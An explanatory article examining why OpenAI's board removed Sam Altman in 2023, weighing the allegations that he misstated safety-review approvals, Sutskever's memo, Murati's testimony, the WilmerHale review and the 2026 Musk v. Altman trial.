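# Judging an AI executive's candor instead of judging AI risk: the OpenAI board's case against Sam Altman

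## What did OpenAI's board say when it removed Sam Altman?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board removed Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, and gave one public reason, that he was "not consistently candid" with the board. The directors did not name any product or accuse the company of building a dangerous model. Altman was back in charge within days. The dispute over his removal has continued in interviews, a law firm's review and, in spring 2026, a jury trial. Much of it is about whether he was honest with the directors who oversaw him.

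### A nonprofit board in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In its Charter, a short public list of principles, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

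Computing power for this work costs billions of dollars, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. Under what OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" arrangement, the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's more recent restructuring, quotes a clause in the company's later operating agreement that also puts the duty to the mission ahead of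 "any obligation to generate a profit".

OpenAI's directors could not measure "benefits all of humanity" the way directors of an ordinary company can measure performance by earnings and share price. Some of their commitments also required a judgment about the technology itself. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to AGI first. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Nobody could apply that clause without knowing a good deal about what OpenAI's and its rivals' systems could do.

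Much of that knowledge had to come from management. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified in 2026 as a paid expert for Musk, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the officers who run the organization, and that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of that work. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported his testimony and that of Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who removed Altman. McCauley said she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure built to resist pressure from investors, but that it needed the organization's leadership to keep the board informed. Helen Toner, another of those directors, had made the same point in a May 2024 podcast interview, calling the chief executive a board's "main conduit to the company" and its "main source of information" (transcript in Transformer, *Sam Altman was 'outright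 lying to the board', says former board member*).

Toner and McCauley both lost their board seats in the dispute, and they have an interest in how people remember it. Still, the dependence they describe is common among part-time directors. It was not total at OpenAI, because half of the directors worked at the company.

### The six directors

Three directors had left the board earlier in 2023, leaving six. In the blog post *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber records that Shivon Zilis left in March and Will Hurd, who was running for president, left in July.

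The board had six members, including Altman. Brockman, the company's president, chaired it, and Sutskever was the company's chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, were independent directors who did not work at OpenAI and held no equity in it. They served without pay, according to Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman*.

The people who removed Altman differed in their technical expertise. Sutskever was an expert, and was as well placed as anyone on the board to assess a model directly. He held a doctorate in computer science from the University of Toronto, had worked as a research scientist at Google, and was an author of more than 130 research papers. In 2023 he was also co-leading OpenAI's "Superalignment" project, which aimed to keep AI systems much more capable than people from doing harm. The company had assigned 20% of its computing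 power to the project.

Toner's background was in AI policy. She was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had studied China's AI industry as an affiliate of a research center at Oxford, and had worked as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. OpenAI (2021) praised her "deep expertise in AI policy and global AI strategy research" when it appointed her.

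D'Angelo and McCauley, who had both joined the board in 2018, came from technology companies. D'Angelo had been Facebook's chief technology officer from 2006 to 2008 and ran Quora, the question-and-answer site. In 2023 he was also developing Poe, an AI chat platform. Goswami and Capoot reported for CNBC in *Sam Altman's back. Here's who's on the new OpenAI board* that McCauley had led GeoSim Systems, which makes 3D models of cities, and held a part-time research post at the RAND Corporation.

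None of the three independent directors had built a frontier model, as the most capable AI systems of the day are called. They understood software, institutions, or the policy debate about AI risk, and were non-experts only in that they lacked the hands-on experience to judge for themselves whether a particular new system was dangerous or had been tested well enough.

The three independent directors and Sutskever, the board's most technically qualified member, voted to remove Altman. The independents held three of the six seats, one short of a majority, so they needed a fourth vote. Toner later said that Sutskever's concerns were a starting point for the decision. The case is therefore an imperfect example of lay directors judging an executive.

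### The statement of 17 November

In *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023), the directors wrote that after "a deliberative review process" they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". They said they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would become interim chief executive, and Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job at the company.

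The key sentence contains two claims, one about Altman's conduct and one about its effect on the board. The second matters more than readers have tended to notice, because it explains why the directors thought a failure of candor was grounds for dismissal. Directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them have trouble overseeing anything, including safety, money and staffing.

The directors did not say what Altman had failed to be candid about, when, or whether he had told them something false or withheld something. They identified no model and claimed no safety failure. The announcement used the word "safety" only to describe Murati's duties. A reader that Friday could not have told whether the problem had to do with AI at all. Almost the only detail about Altman's conduct was the word "consistently", which points to repeated behavior rather than a single incident.

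In the days that followed, the board still refused to give specific reasons, PBS reported that week. People speculated about the cause, including that some technical advance had frightened the directors. Toner rejected that theory in December 2023, when she told the *Wall Street Journal* that the firing was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). She denied it again in the 2024 interview and blamed years of dishonest behavior (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). At the trial she described "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause".

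Yet one of the complaints Toner listed in 2024 was that Altman had given the board "inaccurate information" about the company's few formal safety processes. A director can object to getting a false account of how the company checks its models without having a view on whether a model is dangerous. Toner's complaint was of this kind, which is why the dispute over Altman's honesty bears on AI safety.

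Testifying on 12 May 2026, Altman disagreed with witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, Associated Press). Bret Taylor, who has chaired OpenAI's board since Altman's return, responded to Toner's 2024 interview by saying he was disappointed that she continued "to revisit these issues". He pointed to the law firm's review and to the large majority of employees who had asked for Altman's reinstatement.

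### From the removal to the trial

Most of the staff demanded the board's resignation over the weekend after the announcement, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the decision. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. The company made his return formal on 29 November, with a new initial board of three: Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, gained a seat as a non-voting observer.

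The new board had promised an independent review. Taylor and Summers formed a committee, later known as the Special Committee, to oversee it, and on 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, declared its full confidence in Altman, returned him to the board and added three new directors.

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now runs a competing AI business, filed *Musk v. Altman* in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission. The trial opened in federal court in Oakland in April 2026, with Musk, Brockman, Sutskever and Taylor among the witnesses, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Jurors also watched recorded testimony from Toner and McCauley. The trial produced a good deal of sworn evidence about Altman's candor. On 18 May, however, the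 jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and they did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

The nonprofit whose board removed Altman has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. It controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to advance a stated mission. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists directors with technical training of a kind the independent directors of 2023 did not have. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in August 2024 and chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the company. In September 2026 OpenAI added Paul Christiano, who once led its research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

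### Candor and proxies

Candor from a chief executive means telling the board the truth and volunteering what it needs to know, which is a stricter standard than not lying. An executive who says a team has finished testing a product, when it hasn't started, has said something false. An executive who never mentions a launch that the directors would have wanted to discuss has said nothing false but still hasn't been candid. An executive might also tell the head of research that the lawyers want a delay, and tell the lawyers that the head of research asked for it. Both accounts sound plausible, and the conflict comes out only if the head of research and the lawyers talk to each other.

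Toner accused Altman of withholding information, of misrepresentation and, "in some cases", of outright lies. She said he could offer an innocuous explanation for any individual case. This could describe an evasive executive, or a busy one whose directors have stopped trusting him, because some innocuous explanations are true and what a board "needs to know" is partly a matter of opinion. The standard is clear enough in the abstract, but it is hard to apply to a particular case in which an executive didn't tell the board something.

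A proxy is something observable that people judge in place of something they cannot assess directly. A lender cannot know whether a stranger will repay a loan, so she looks at how he repaid earlier ones. She may misread his record, perhaps because he has hidden a default. Even if she reads it correctly, she may lose her money because an honest borrower with a perfect history loses his job.

OpenAI's independent directors could not directly assess the danger of a new model, but they could use the chief executive's candor, above all about safety processes, as a proxy. They never described their decision that way. In their November statement, they treated candor as something a board needs in order to function, which is a more modest claim than treating it as evidence about risk. But a board with a duty to humanity and no independent way to test a model will be drawn toward the larger claim,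 and it can then make the same two mistakes as the lender. It may misjudge whether the executive is being candid, because it can't assess the risk itself, and it may misjudge how much his candor, or lack of it, reveals about the risk.

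## What was Altman alleged to have misstated about safety reviews, and how strong is the evidence?

Altman's critics describe three episodes in which he gave people wrong or incomplete information about OpenAI's safety reviews. All three involve the deployment safety board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft panel that approved certain models and features before release. The DSB was separate from the board of directors that fired Altman, and the directors had to learn of its decisions from others.

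In each episode the dispute is over whether a review had happened or needed to happen, as with the statement "the DSB approved this feature". Nobody accuses Altman here of misstating whether a safety step was good enough to show that a model is acceptably safe. Toner told the jury that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the DSB's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. On her account, even a truthful report of a DSB approval would have been weak evidence that a model was safe.

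Most of the detail comes from two pieces of journalism. The first is an excerpt from a book about OpenAI by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, published in March 2025 and based on what *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* calls "insider accounts". *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, a critic of Altman who thinks the board was right to fire him, sets out the excerpt's main factual claims. The second is a long *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than a hundred people and read the memos that Sutskever had prepared for the directors. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* covered it on 6 April 2026.

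### The GPT-4 features

In December 2022, three months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Altman met with the directors and, according to Farrow and Marantz in the *New Yorker*, assured them that a safety panel had approved a variety of features in the model. Toner asked for the documentation. In Hagey's version, as thezvi summarizes it, Altman had named three enhancements and Toner found that the panel had approved only one. Farrow and Marantz report that the two most controversial features lacked approval. One let users fine-tune the model, or train it further for a specific task, and the other deployed it as a personal assistant.

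This allegation comes closest to what the board announced in November 2023. Altman made a statement to directors about a safety process, and a director compared it with the paperwork. If the reporting is right, his statement was false.

It is harder to say whether Altman knew that the approvals were missing, repeated what a subordinate had told him, or treated approvals he expected as approvals he had. The DSB's documents can show which features it had approved by a certain date, but not what Altman believed then. His exact words also matter, because "the panel has approved these" is a different claim from "these are going through the panel", but Farrow and Marantz do not quote him. Minutes of the meeting, or the memories of others in the room, would help.

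GPT-4 was still unreleased, so the panel could still review the features before the public got them, which limits the harm the misstatement could have done. That time didn't help the directors much, because a director who believes a review is finished has no reason to ask about it again.

Farrow and Marantz print no reply from Altman or OpenAI beside this allegation.

### The test in India

As McCauley was leaving that December meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman had not mentioned it during the many hours he spent briefing the directors. *OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, reprints the passage, in which Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, says the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

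The accounts disagree about what Microsoft released. Farrow and Marantz say it was an early version of ChatGPT. Hagey, as summarized by thezvi, describes a test of GPT-4 as "Sydney", an early name for Microsoft's Bing chatbot. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* also calls it GPT-4, and lists the deployment among the red flags that led the board to fire Altman.

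Microsoft skipped the review, and Altman is accused of knowing about the breach and not telling the directors, so the charge depends on when he found out. Nobody claims that he told them the review had taken place.

The evidence on whether Altman knew of the test when he briefed the directors is poor. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an Indian outlet's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, says OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without telling OpenAI's leadership at the time. If Altman still hadn't heard about it when he briefed the directors, he had nothing to disclose. But thezvi's summary of Hagey says Altman allowed Microsoft to run the test, which he couldn't have done without knowing about it. The *New Yorker* passage on McCauley's conversation supports neither version, though it does show that at least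 one employee knew of the test by the end of the meeting and thought it serious enough to tell a director. Messages between the two companies could probably settle the question by showing when Altman first learned of the test.

It seems the directors would have needed to know that OpenAI's largest investor had bypassed a panel the two companies ran together, since the board was relying on that panel. The consequences of the test itself are less clear. Farrow and Marantz write that the lapses in this period caused no security crisis, although Carroll Wainwright, another former researcher, told them the lapses were part of a "continual slide toward emphasizing products over safety". thezvi speculates that the damage may have been lasting, because records of Sydney's behavior entered the data used to train later models, but this has no bearing on whether Altman was candid.

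### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

In 2023, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. According to Murati, then the chief technology officer, Altman told her that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. Farrow and Marantz quote his Slack reply, in which he said he was "confused where sam got that impression".

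Murati has since told the story under oath, in a video deposition that jurors watched on 6 May 2026. When asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had told the truth about the legal department, she said "No." Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reports that Murati found a "misalignment" between the two men's statements and, to be safe, made sure the model went through the DSB. Peters does not name the model, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* matches her testimony to the *New Yorker* story about GPT-4 Turbo.

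The evidence for this episode is stronger than for the other two. Murati heard Altman's statement herself and asked Kwon, whose department Altman had cited, and Kwon answered in writing at the time. Kwon is also not an obvious enemy of Altman's, since he still works at OpenAI, now as chief strategy officer.

Altman may still have misunderstood Kwon, who might have made a looser remark that Altman took for an exemption. The word "impression" is compatible with that. Murati's "No" was also about her own understanding. She could know that Altman's account did not match Kwon's, but not what Altman believed when he spoke to her.

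Altman made this statement to an executive who reported to him, and the directors learned of it from Sutskever's memo. It is therefore direct evidence of how he dealt with his staff, but only indirect evidence of how he dealt with the board. A director could reasonably worry that someone who misreports the lawyers' views to his chief technology officer will also misreport things to directors, but that is an inference.

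At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others it did not need one. Asked to assume this was true, Schizer, the expert on nonprofits, said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice reported. Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman made a false statement but contradicts the claim that there was no review.

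An OpenAI representative told the *New Yorker* that the matter was "not a big deal", which disputes the episode's importance but not Murati's account of it. The reply has some merit, since one Slack message was enough to expose the discrepancy and the review went ahead, but it went ahead because Murati didn't take Altman's word.

| Episode | What critics allege | Who checked | What could confirm or refute it | Kind of account | Reply |
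|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 features | False statement to directors | Toner asked for the documents | DSB approvals, minutes of the meeting | Journalism | None beside the allegation in the *New Yorker* |
| Test in India | Omission in a briefing to directors | An employee told McCauley | DSB records, messages showing when Altman knew | Journalism | None beside the allegation in the *New Yorker* |
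| GPT-4 Turbo | False statement to an executive | Murati asked Kwon | Kwon's message, Kwon's own testimony | Murati's sworn testimony, plus journalism | OpenAI: "not a big deal" |

Many publications have now repeated these stories, which makes the evidence look broader than it is. Farrow and Marantz relied partly on Sutskever's memos, and Sutskever relied heavily on Murati. thezvi calls her clearly a key source for many of the allegations and presumes she was also a source for Hagey's article. The accounts of the Turbo story in Hagey's article, the *New Yorker* and the memo may therefore all come from Murati. Toner and McCauley, who had voted to fire Altman, were the people best placed to tell reporters what happened with the GPT-4 features and the India test.

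### How Sutskever compiled his memo

In the fall of 2023 Sutskever was privately discussing Altman with the three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo about Altman and a separate one about Brockman. On the first page of the Altman memo, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email. He later testified that he had feared a leak, and that Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of the discussions.

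Sutskever gave that testimony in a deposition on 1 October 2025. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, repeatedly asked him how he knew what he had written in the memo. He said most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati, including every one in the section on the Turbo dispute, which he had titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". He had not spoken to Kwon, the "Jason" of the title, or to Diane Yoon, whom he had named as present at meetings between Murati and Altman. When asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

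Some of the memo's evidence was hearsay. For example, Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behavior. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relating a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Altman has long maintained that Y Combinator did not fire him. Farrow and Marantz later spoke to several of its founders and partners and concluded that his departure was not entirely mutual. So the claim may have been partly true, but Sutskever had no good way of knowing that when he passed it on to the directors.

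Eddy then asked Sutskever whether he knew if GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. "I don't know," Sutskever said. Eddy also asked whether he knew if Altman had supported or opposed sending it there. Sutskever answered that he thought he knew at the time, through "secondhand knowledge", but that in hindsight he had not. He said secondhand evidence could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation".

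He withdrew his claim to have known, but this was not quite a retraction, because when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. His answer also separates what Altman told Murati from what Altman himself wanted, which the memo's readers could easily have confused. Altman could have told her that the lawyers saw no need for a DSB review without opposing one himself. Kwon's message is evidence only about what the lawyers thought.

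Seven months later the jury heard Murati's deposition, which gave the firsthand account that Sutskever lacked. She confirmed the main point of his section on the DSB, that Altman and Kwon had said different things. She also said that the model went through the panel, which Sutskever could not confirm even in 2025. The directors could have learned both things in November 2023 by asking Murati and Kwon.

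The memo did contain some direct evidence. A screenshot preserves Kwon's own words, although Murati chose which messages to pass along and the directors could not see what else the two had said to each other. Sutskever also had firsthand knowledge of some of the conduct he described. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. According to thezvi, Hagey's version is that Altman promised to let each of them direct the company's research, so Sutskever heard one of the promises himself.

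Sutskever was not a neutral investigator, because when he sent the memo he already believed the directors should fire Altman and had been considering it for at least a year. He testified that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". In the memo he suggested the directors talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had. He recalled no discussion with the other directors about speaking to the people he had named.

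By the time of the deposition, he had left OpenAI and started another AI company, but he still held a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown in value, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. If anything, these financial ties gave him a reason to soften his account. His admissions about secondhand knowledge helped OpenAI's case, but they also seem plausible, and they are specific enough that Kwon, Lightcap or Yoon could contradict them.

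### What Murati wanted the board to do

Much of the case depends on Murati's account, so her own view of it matters. She testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he had at times deceived her and others, had pitted executives against one another and had undermined her in her job, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Khaleej Times also reports her saying that Altman was "creating chaos", but Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributes the chaos to Musk. The Khaleej Times version seems more likely because the rest of her reported testimony is about Altman's management.

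Yet she testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive, that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and that after the removal the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She said her criticism was "completely management related". Peters quotes her as saying she was asking Altman to lead with clarity and "not undermine my ability to do my job".

This makes her a more believable witness about what Altman said to her. Unlike Sutskever, she was not building a case for his dismissal. She does have an interest now, since she left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, but Kwon's message predates both events and matches her account. She also told the *New Yorker*, of what she gave the directors, "Everything I shared was accurate, and I stand behind all of it."

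Murati's testimony does less to support the directors' decision to fire Altman. She and Sutskever had seen much of the same material, but he concluded that the board should fire Altman and she concluded that it should keep him. Someone can believe her whole account of the Turbo episode and still think it called for a hard conversation with Altman rather than his removal.

McCauley drew the harsher conclusion in her own deposition, describing "buckets of concerns", including lies and resistance to oversight, and "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behavior. She said the directors were hearing that others at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified, according to The Mendocino Voice. Her sworn testimony shows that the directors' distrust went well beyond one Slack exchange, but it is much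 more general than Murati's account and so harder to check.

### The allegations that were not about safety reviews

One of three other complaints that shaped the directors' opinion of Altman was that he did not tell them in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times notes that she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly a disinterested witness, but Hagey's account agrees with hers on the main point. How serious the omission was depends partly on what management expected at the time. Because ChatGPT became one of the best-known products in the world, the omission may look worse now than it did to the people preparing the launch.

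Another concerns the OpenAI Startup Fund, the company's investment fund, which Altman owned without telling the board. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, he explained that the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons. That may well be why he owned the fund, but it does not explain why he didn't tell the board. OpenAI limited directors' financial interests, so the board had an obvious reason to want to know about its members' holdings.

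The last complaint involves Toner, who published a paper in October 2023 on how AI companies can signal a commitment to safety. She compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. She wrote that by holding back its chatbot, Anthropic had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have set off elsewhere. Altman wanted her off the board. Hagey reports that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave, and that McCauley had said no such thing. According to thezvi, Hagey calls this the most egregious of the lies. Thezvi considers it sufficient grounds for dismissal.

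Toner's decision to publish the paper while she was a director was open to question. Sutskever testified that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate", that he had discussed her possible departure with Altman, and that at one point he had supported it. But a good reason for wanting a director to leave doesn't justify inventing another director's opinion. If Hagey's account is right, Altman tried to change who sat on the board by misleading one of its members. The board's stated complaint was that it could not do its job, and this episode fits that complaint better than the Turbo episode does, though it has nothing to do with any safety review. Altman's alleged claim was also easy to check, because Sutskever and McCauley only had to talk to each other.

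Altman has mostly answered these accusations in general terms. When The Verge asked him why the directors had lost trust in him, he said it would be "a better question for them". He told Farrow and Marantz that, especially early in his career, he had been "too much of a conflict avoider". People on a call with him after the firing recall that the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception, and that he replied, "I can't change my personality." One board member took this as an admission that he lies and would keep lying. Altman says he does not remember the exchange but might have meant that he tries to be a unifying force.

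Sue Yoon, a former director, told the *New Yorker* that Altman was "not this Machiavellian villain" and that he was able to convince himself of the shifting claims in his own sales pitches. Someone like that could sincerely tell Murati that the lawyers had cleared a model after a conversation that Kwon remembered quite differently. Altman would not have been lying, though the board would still have been getting unreliable information.

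Farrow and Marantz found that the memos described an accumulation of incidents, each of which a reader might dismiss on its own, but contained no single piece of conclusive evidence. The directors who lost their seats demanded an outside investigation into the incidents before they left.

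## Did the WilmerHale review contradict the former directors?

WilmerHale mostly did not contradict the former directors. It concluded that they removed Altman because they had stopped trusting him, which is also the reason they gave. It criticized how they removed him and thought his conduct had not required removal. Taylor and Summers have nonetheless cited the review as a rebuttal of Toner and McCauley. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because they have only OpenAI's own summary of the review.

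### What WilmerHale found

OpenAI's summary of the review, published on 8 March 2024, is only a few paragraphs long. WilmerHale's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and other witnesses. They looked at the management and governance problems that people had brought to the old board, and at others they found themselves. They also evaluated "various corporate actions", which OpenAI does not identify.

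According to the summary, WilmerHale found that:

- a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to the events of 17 November;
- the board's public statement that day "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons;
- the directors thought that removing Altman would ease "internal management challenges", and did not expect it to destabilize the company;
- their decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", nor out of worries about how fast the company was moving, its finances or what it had told investors, customers and business partners;
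- they acted on a shortened schedule, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman address their concerns;
- they acted within their broad discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The Special Committee then recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. Taylor announced that "we have unanimously concluded" they were the right leaders. D'Angelo was one of three directors at the time, so if Taylor was speaking for the whole board, D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman in November and endorsed him by March.

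The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. OpenAI does not say that WilmerHale's findings led to either change. But the former directors had complained about Altman's undisclosed ownership of the Startup Fund, and McCauley had learned of the India test only because an employee took her aside.

### What OpenAI left out of the summary

The old board had accused Altman of one thing, a lack of candor, and the summary contains no finding on whether he was candid.

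WilmerHale came closest to judging the directors' reasons when it found that the November statement was accurate. But it was confirming that the directors had given their real reasons, not that those reasons were sound. Similarly, a reporter could establish that a juror voted to convict because she didn't believe the defendant's alibi, without knowing whether the alibi was true.

Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, wrote on the day OpenAI published the summary that it "stopped short of explaining" where the loss of trust had come from. She also wrote that the review had found the board "should not have fired Altman", which goes further than OpenAI's statement that his conduct "did not mandate removal". If his conduct did not mandate removal, the directors were free to keep him, but they may still have had good reasons to fire him. OpenAI does not say whether his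 conduct gave them such reasons, or how strong they were.

WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal doesn't show that he never lied to the board about safety. That inference assumes such lies would mandate removal, which depends on what "mandate" meant, and OpenAI didn't explain it. The word could refer to a legal duty, to Altman's contract or to WilmerHale's own sense of good governance. If it refers to a legal duty, the finding is probably weak evidence about his honesty, because a board can usually reprimand a dishonest executive and keep him.

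The summary does not say whether Altman was candid, and that omission may indicate what WilmerHale found. The Special Committee released the summary on the day he rejoined the board, when a finding that he had been candid would have been welcome, so WilmerHale probably made no such finding. It may have concluded that he was not candid, or it may never have decided the question. The committee could also have had its own reasons for saying little, such as not wanting to restart the quarrel with the directors who had left.

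The list of things that did not cause the firing has a similar gap. It includes the company's statements to investors, customers and business partners, but not Altman's statements to the board.

### The exchange in *The Economist*

Toner and McCauley defended the removal in *The Economist* on 26 May 2024, early in what Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) called a "week of dueling op-eds". They cited the board's duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission", according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They wrote that Altman's long-standing behavior had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". The Decoder reported that they also accused him of fostering a "toxic culture of lying".

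The former directors used their own experience to argue for government oversight of the whole industry, which gave them a reason to stress the parts that concerned safety. "Without external oversight, this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable," they wrote (quoted in TIME, 2024). As further evidence, they pointed to Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior staff who worked on safety.

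Toner's podcast interview, in which she complained about safety processes, came out two days later and was more specific. Fortune quoted her as saying of the chatbot's launch, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

Taylor and Summers replied in *The Economist* on 30 May that they did not accept the former directors' account. They wrote that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that their first step had been to commission an outside review, to which both women gave "ample input". They said OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They also wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues".

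The point about ChatGPT helps to explain why management might not have thought the launch worth a call to the directors, but it isn't evidence that anyone called them. The testimony that Altman was forthcoming deserves some weight, since Taylor and Summers were dealing with him almost every day. But it is about 2024, after one board had fired him for a lack of candor, and he might well have been more careful after that. It is weak evidence of what he told different directors in 2022 and 2023.

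Taylor and Summers also wrote that the review "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated" replacing Altman. In one sense this follows from the summary, because if nothing he did mandated removal, then no safety concern did. But the summary mentions only "product safety or security", which is much narrower than "any kind of AI safety concern". A false statement to directors about a safety review is an AI safety concern, but it may not count as a concern about product safety or security. In any case, the former directors had not claimed that a safety concern made the firing necessary.

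Marcus was harsher about Taylor and Summers's reply. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, he granted that some of it was true but doubted that they had written it in good faith.

### Do the accounts conflict?

A board can lose trust in an executive over false statements about safety reviews without believing that any product is unsafe. Suppose a charity's treasurer tells the trustees that outside accountants have approved the books, but a trustee learns that they haven't started. The trustees might fire him without knowing whether any money is missing. An investigator could later write, truthfully, that the dismissal did not arise out of concerns about the charity's finances, though the trustees might find that wording odd because he had lied about a review of those finances.

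WilmerHale's finding on product safety has the same ambiguity. If "concerns regarding product safety" means a belief that some OpenAI product was dangerous, everyone agrees that this was not why the board fired Altman. Toner said much the same to the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2023, three months before OpenAI published the summary.

If the phrase also covers worries about whether safety reviews were happening and whether the directors were getting accurate reports of them, the finding contradicts Toner's interview and the op-ed. It would also be hard to reconcile with Sutskever's memo, which had a whole section on the dispute over the DSB. The memo makes the narrower meaning seem more likely, assuming WilmerHale's lawyers saw it.

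A skeptic could argue, with some justification, that the former directors changed their emphasis. Toner talked about trust in December 2023, and safety processes became more prominent in May 2024, when she and McCauley were arguing for regulation. The memo proves that the complaint about safety reviews predates the firing, so Toner did not make it up afterward, but it doesn't show how much the complaint mattered to each director's vote. In their 2026 testimony, both women described an accumulation of problems rather than one decisive complaint.

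WilmerHale's real disagreement with the old board was over procedure. In November the directors wrote that their decision followed "a deliberative review process". WilmerHale found that they had acted without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side. Both can be true, since the independent directors and Sutskever had been discussing Altman privately for weeks. But many readers of the November statement must have pictured something closer to an investigation, and a board accusing Altman of a lack of candor should have described its own process more carefully.

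### Three explanations for the loss of trust

The finding that trust broke down does not establish why. The directors may have fallen out with Altman personally, or they may have felt they could no longer oversee the company. Or they may have disagreed with him about safety and presented the disagreement as a complaint about his honesty.

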